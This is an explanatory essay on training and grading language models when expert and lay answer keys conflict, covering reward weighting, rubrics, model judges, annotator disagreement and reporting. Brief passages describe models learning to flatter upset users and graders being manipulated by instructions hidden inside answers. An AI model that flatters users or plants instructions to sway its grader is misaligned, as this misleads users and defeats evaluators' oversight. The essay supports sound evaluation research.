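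The weight also means little unless both scores use the same scale, and a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Doubling all the ordinary raters' scores would raise their preference for B from 0.3 to 0.6, and A would then win only if the expert weight were above 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. B would therefore win under a reward that the team still described as "40% expert".

A mixture can also favor an answer that neither group likes best. If answer C scores 0.7 with both groups, its combined score is 0.7 at any weighting, so it wins whenever the experts' weight is between 0.25 and 0.5. C might be a good reply that explains both standards. It might also be a reply such as "antibiotics may help some people with colds", which is medically wrong but vague enough that neither group objects strongly.

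A minimum score helps with this. If an answer needs at least 0.8 from the experts before the ordinary raters' scores count, only A qualifies. With a minimum of 0.6, A and C both qualify, and the ordinary raters choose C. A minimum suits medicine better than an average does, but the team still has to choose the minimum, and the model still learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge.

Pooling expert and ordinary ratings into one dataset is riskier than averaging two separate rewards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the models irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. If experts and ordinary raters choose opposite answers for reasons the data don't record, a reward model may learn to favor bullet points instead. The researchers got better results when they wrote down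 what each preference was about before training.

### Teaching the model to recognize the standard

Writing down the reason for a preference also lets the team train the model to use different standards in different settings. The team places a conflict item in several contexts. Paul's question could appear in a logic quiz, in a message from Paul, and on its own. The preferred reply is the logical answer for the quiz, the everyday answer for Paul, and both answers, each labeled with its standard, when there is no context.

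Suppose half of the users need the experts' standard, half need the ordinary one, and A and B have the same scores as before. Judged by the standard each user needs, a model that always gives A scores an average of 0.7, and one that always gives B scores 0.6. A model that matches the answer to the user scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85. It can misjudge up to three users in eight before it does worse than always giving A.

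A model's average score can hide dangerous mistakes. A logic student loses a mark if the model misreads a question, but a worker could die if the model gives the everyday reading of a safety sign. The training data should therefore include ambiguous requests where the right response is to ask what the user means, or to follow the safer standard until the user explains.

The model may also learn the wrong cue. If every logic example contains the word "quiz", it can learn to respond to that word rather than to the kind of question. If users who sound upset tend to get the ordinary answer in the training data, it can learn to tell upset people what they want to hear, which is a less visible form of the GPT-4o problem. The model may switch entirely from one standard to the other, as the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments did between law and justice, even though many real questions require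 a mix of both.

A model rewarded for pointing out where the two standards differ may start to report a difference on every question, even questions about dice. The training data therefore need many items where experts and ordinary people agree and the preferred response is a plain answer, as well as items where they disagree but one side is wrong.

Expert rubrics can make a model rigid in any of these schemes. Suppose a rubric for the landlord's promise gives points for saying that a promise isn't enforceable unless the tenant gave something in return. One tenant has turned down another apartment because of the promise. A good answer would say that this could make the promise enforceable, but it would lose the points for contradicting the criterion. A human grader might notice the problem and give the points anyway. In training, the same criterion can score thousands of answers, and the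 model learns to stop mentioning that relying on a promise can make it enforceable.

Röttger and colleagues point out that even very thorough guidelines leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. A model judge will also fill them somehow. Rubric writers can reduce the resulting errors by specifying the facts that make each criterion apply, and by regularly reading answers that score badly on the rubric but that users rate highly. Some of those answers will flatter the user, and others will involve cases the experts forgot.

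The team can test what the model has learned by changing one detail at a time in conflict items it kept out of training. Moving Paul's question from a message to a logic exercise should change the answer, but calling the exercise "homework" instead of a "quiz" should not, nor should adding that the student hopes to hear that Paul got paid.

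## Grading answers and reporting results when the keys conflict

A team that trains a model to one standard has to grade it by the same standard. A different one can enter when someone writes the grading criteria or when a person or model judge applies them. A legal model trained on codified rules could lose points because its grader prefers short, reassuring answers, and the low score would look like a lack of legal knowledge.

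### Who writes the criteria

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria from five dietitians, five math teachers, ten people who had sought that kind of help, and five language models. They all wrote criteria for grading a chatbot's replies, first from the user's request alone and then after reading three replies to it. Here are some of the results, in shortened form:

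| Request | An expert's criterion | A lay user's criterion | A model's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast advice | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the cereal's added sugar and its possible effects |
| Losing weight | Don't suggest specific diets such as keto | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
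| A student's algebra mistake | Point out that the student divided instead of subtracting | Ask questions that help the student relearn the step | Use correct notation and show each calculation |

On weight loss, the model's criterion resembles the dietitian's, but it leaves the grader to decide whether a diet is harmful. A reply that recommends keto fails the dietitian's criterion but passes the model's if the grader doesn't think keto is harmful.

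Some criteria contradicted each other. One dietitian wanted replies to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model's criterion required them to explain it. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion required a breakdown of the later steps. The lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and none of them wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe.

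Experts' criteria need checking too. For a question about Crohn's disease, one dietitian wanted the reply to recommend drinking half an ounce of fluid per pound of body weight. That sounds more like a rule of thumb than a clinical guideline.

The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about layout or ease of understanding, but they added several after reading some replies. One also added a ban on two diets that a reply had recommended. The models' later criteria mostly described what the replies already contained. If every reply leaves out a warning, criteria written this way will leave it out too.

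Szymanski and colleagues recommend consulting experts before anyone has seen an answer, and again afterward if the budget allows. A team can then revise the criteria using one batch of answers and grade a different batch. The study was small. Its models date from 2024 or earlier and were given only minimal instructions, so newer models may write more specific criteria.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

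Even a rubric written by experts can miss what makes one answer better than another. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance.

Fifty-one practicing lawyers then graded the answers, alternating between two methods from task to task. On one task, a lawyer scored three answers with an expert-written rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one in each. The same pool of lawyers therefore used both methods, but nobody graded the same task both ways.

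When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments, the comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, versus 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparing two answers was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, versus 4.7 for scoring one answer with the rubric.

The gap between individual judgments was much smaller. A lawyer comparing two answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pooling judgments widens the gap. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would be right about 64% of the time. A team with only one lawyer per answer should expect a gap closer to the smaller one.

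Much of the advantage may also come from length. In the original comparisons, the answer from the higher level was longer 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of lawyers' choices that favored the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If Q is the advantage from quality and L is the advantage from length, in percentage points, then

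50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage is associated with length. The calculation assumes that extra length helps an excellent answer as much as a weaker one, and the margin of error is wide. It also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer answer may cover more. They clearly weren't just picking the longer answer, or they would have matched the intended order nearly every time.

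The result also depends on what "quality" meant. The instructions varied qualities such as depth and nuance, while the rubrics also awarded points for particular content. In about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, answers from different levels earned the same points. One task was to identify the form a company should file for a contested proxy statement, and its rubric had only two criteria. If all three answers named the right form, equal scores would accurately reflect their correctness, even though one answer was more thorough.

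When the keys conflict, a lawyer's preference for one answer about the landlord's promise doesn't show whether the lawyer thinks it states the law better or explains it better. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that a comparison only ranks an answer against others and gives no grade that holds when the group changes. A model can rank first even when every model gets the law wrong.

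Graders can combine the methods by using a short rubric to reject answers that miss something essential under the chosen standard, then comparing the ones that pass. They should also know which standard to use for the comparison, since a judge and a tenant mean different things by "better."

### The standard inside a model judge

A model judge applies some standard even when nobody has given it one. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this by asking three models whether medical answers left out information that patients needed. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, which has extra medical training.

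The researchers used two sets of answers. The first contained 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and clinicians had rated how much harm each omission could cause. The second came from 1,281 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer in this set met the physicians' criteria, so a model partly determined the "clinician" labels.

In randomly chosen pairs of one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges rated the incomplete one as worse 49 to 56% of the time on the first set and 50 to 66% on the second. Guessing would give 50%. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

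An F1 score could have hidden this failure. In the first set, 34% of the answers were incomplete. A judge that called every answer incomplete would find all of them and be right 34% of the time, so its F1 would be

2 × 0.34 × 1 / (0.34 + 1) ≈ 0.51

The best real judge scored 0.52. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes raised F1 a lot, but mainly because the judges labeled more answers incomplete, not because they got much better at identifying which ones were.

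Even when a model judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model's was a missing list of danger signs and of conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who fixes the omissions in the model's critique may leave the one that worried the clinician.

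The judges did far better on the HealthBench answers when they had the physicians' criteria to check, ranking a random pair correctly 85 to 93% of the time. DeLucia and colleagues set this result aside because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to create the labels, so it mostly shows that models agree with each other. But on the first set, where the judges had to write their own checklists, they again did no better than chance. OpenAI also found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on specific criteria about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Together, these results suggest that a model judge is better at applying an expert's standard than at writing one.

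A team using a newer judge can test it on a sample of answers that its chosen panel has graded, comparing the judge's reasons and verdicts with the panel's. The test should include some answers that try to manipulate the judge. *SoK* covers research in which attacks that hid instructions inside an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time on average.

### What a score means when experts disagree

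Experts often disagree about open-ended work, so a model's answer can differ from the key and still agree with many experts. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model must pick the better proposal in each pair. Each label comes from one person, who had to be strongly confident after the discussion and to have scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

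Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterward. Keeping only strongly confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a large gap in scores raised it further. The 77% therefore describes pairs on which someone had a clear preference, and agreement about research proposals in general is much lower.

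Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models in the study, at 60%. Guessing would score 50% and another researcher would score about 77%, which makes 77% a more useful comparison than 100%. The model covered (60 − 50)/(77 − 50), or 37%, of the distance between guessing and the other researcher's score.

A model could in principle score above 77%. Suppose each pair has an answer that most researchers would give, and each researcher gives it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers match if both give that answer or neither does:

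a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

The solution is a ≈ 0.87, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would match the labels about 87% of the time. A score well above that could mean the model had learned the habits of whoever wrote the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and when models saw examples of earlier ratings, they often justified their choices by citing a particular researcher's favorite techniques. The 87% is rough, since some pairs are harder than others and the people who set the labels were unusually confident.

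The human estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on only 85 pairs (the other seven produced ties) and often combines scores from different people. In addition, four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those proposals, 52 pairs remain, the human figure drops to 70%, and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap between the model and the researchers then narrows from 17 points to 8. With so few pairs, either percentage could easily be off by ten points.

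It also helps to report contested items separately here. On 63 pairs, most of the other researchers' ratings supported the label, and on 16 pairs most opposed it. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the first group and 56% of the second. Sixteen pairs are too few to show a real difference, but a point in the second group has a different meaning, because the model got it by agreeing with one researcher and disagreeing with most of the others.

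Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. Talking can fix those problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading won't remove these disagreements, so a key with one answer per pair will always hide some of them.

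### What a majority label leaves out

The same problem affects judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) that disagreements among raters often persisted with more ratings or a different amount of context. They argued that researchers should test whether a model captures the whole spread of human answers.

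*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much disagreement a single label can hide. Five people labeled each of 225 SNLI items originally labeled "neither" (no entailment and no contradiction). All five agreed on 105 items, four agreed on 68, and they were more divided on the other 52. A majority key would discard 164 of the 1,125 judgments and have no answer for four tied items.

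The people in the minority weren't just guessing. On items that split three to two, average confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items. More evidence didn't settle the disagreements either. The first sentence in each item was originally a photo caption, so the researchers later showed the same people the photo instead. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85.

Riedler and colleagues also asked people for the reasons behind their labels. Among the items where the pattern of disagreement changed, there were 157 cases out of 850 in which someone kept the same label but gave a different reason. As with the medical judges, people can choose the same label while applying different standards. The researchers had picked items whose labels were likely to change with the photo, so these figures don't show how common disagreement is in other datasets.

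To score a model against the spread of answers, a team can use the total variation distance. For each possible answer, it takes the difference between the share of people who chose that answer and the probability the model gave it. It ignores the signs, adds up the differences and halves the total. A score of 0 means the two spreads are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Here is an invented item:

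| | People | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It follows | 60% | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| Neither | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| It contradicts | 10% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Matches the majority? | | yes | yes | no |
| Distance from people | | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Model Z misses the majority's answer but describes people's views better than Model X, which is correct under a majority key but excludes the view held by four in ten people.

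Entropy measures only how evenly answers are spread, so it can't replace this comparison. On 27 of Riedler and colleagues' items, everyone agreed on one label for the text and a different label for the photo. Entropy was zero in both cases, although every answer had changed. Similarly, a model's answers can have the same entropy as people's even if the model favors answers that most people reject.

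The human percentages need to come from a large panel. Even if a model gave the true 60–30–10 split, its distance from a random panel of 100 people would average about 0.05, and from a panel of five about 0.23, which is worse than Model Z's score.

A team can get the model's percentages from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, as Riedler and colleagues did, by asking it the question many times, or by asking it to estimate how many people would choose each answer. The last method often suits a chatbot best, because a good assistant can estimate how much people disagree while still giving every user the same answer.

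Each panel needs its own spread of answers. If 90 of 100 logicians say that Mary's sentence doesn't settle whether Paul got paid, and 88 of 100 ordinary people say "no", a combined panel splits almost evenly, which hides the fact that each group has a definite answer. Some items shouldn't have a spread as their target, because a model that matched it would be copying people's mistakes, as on the syllogism about dogs and canines.

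### One test with two keys

Suppose a test has 200 items. The expert key and the ordinary raters' key agree on 160 of them and conflict on the other 40. Two models take the test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed items (160) | 150 (94%) | 152 (95%) |
| Conflict items (40), expert key | 36 (90%) | 10 (25%) |
| Conflict items (40), lay key | 4 (10%) | 30 (75%) |
| All items, expert key | 186 (93%) | 162 (81%) |
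| All items, lay key | 154 (77%) | 182 (91%) |
| Average of the two keys | 85% | 86% |

Model A leads by 12 points on the expert key and trails by 14 on the lay key, so if only one of these results is published, the choice of key determines which model wins. The models do about equally well on the 160 items where the two groups agree, since a difference of two items could easily be chance. Their scores differ on the other items because they follow different standards.

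Averaging the scores from the two keys hides which key a model's answers match on the conflict items. An answer to a conflict item can match only one key, so it adds half a point to the average whichever key it matches. Model A's average is (150 + 40/2)/200, or 85%. If Model A switched to the lay answer on all 40 conflict items, its average would still be 85%.

The size of the lead also depends on how many conflict items the test includes. With 20 conflict items instead of 40 and the same success rates, Model A would lead on the expert key by about 5 points. A team that searched for conflict items should say so, because its totals won't reflect how often users would notice a difference.

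A model that gives both answers needs separate treatment. Suppose Model C gets 150 agreed items right and gives both answers to every conflict item. If the grader awards a point whenever the key's answer appears anywhere in the reply, Model C scores 95% on both keys. A model that couldn't match the answers to their standards would get the same score by listing both. The grader should give credit only if the reply connects each answer to the right standard, and should report the result on its own line. When the user's purpose is clear, the reply should also start with the answer the user needs.

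### What a report should state

Most of this fits in a short paragraph or table next to the score. Readers need to know:

- Whose answers the key records, and why. "Expert key" could mean a statute, a panel of lawyers or the votes of judges. "We used the statute as of June 2026, because tenants will rely on the answers in disputes" tells readers what the score measures and lets them object to the choice.
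- How many people were on each panel and how many judged each item, along with how the team recruited them and the exact question they answered. A panel of 300 sounds large, but if each person judged a few items, there may be only five answers per item. If one person supplied a large share of the labels, the report should give that share.
- How well the members of each panel agreed with each other. This shows what a good score would look like. If a model judge did the grading, the report should also name the judge and say how well it agreed with the same panel, on a sample of the same items.
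- Scores on agreed and conflict items separately, with the number of items in each group and the results under both keys. Readers who prefer the other standard can then work out the result for themselves.
- What the team did with unresolved items, such as those on which the experts split or nobody could decide between the keys. The team may have dropped them, accepted either answer or scored them against the spread of answers. The report should say how many there were, because dropping 50 hard items from a test of 250 can raise every model's score.
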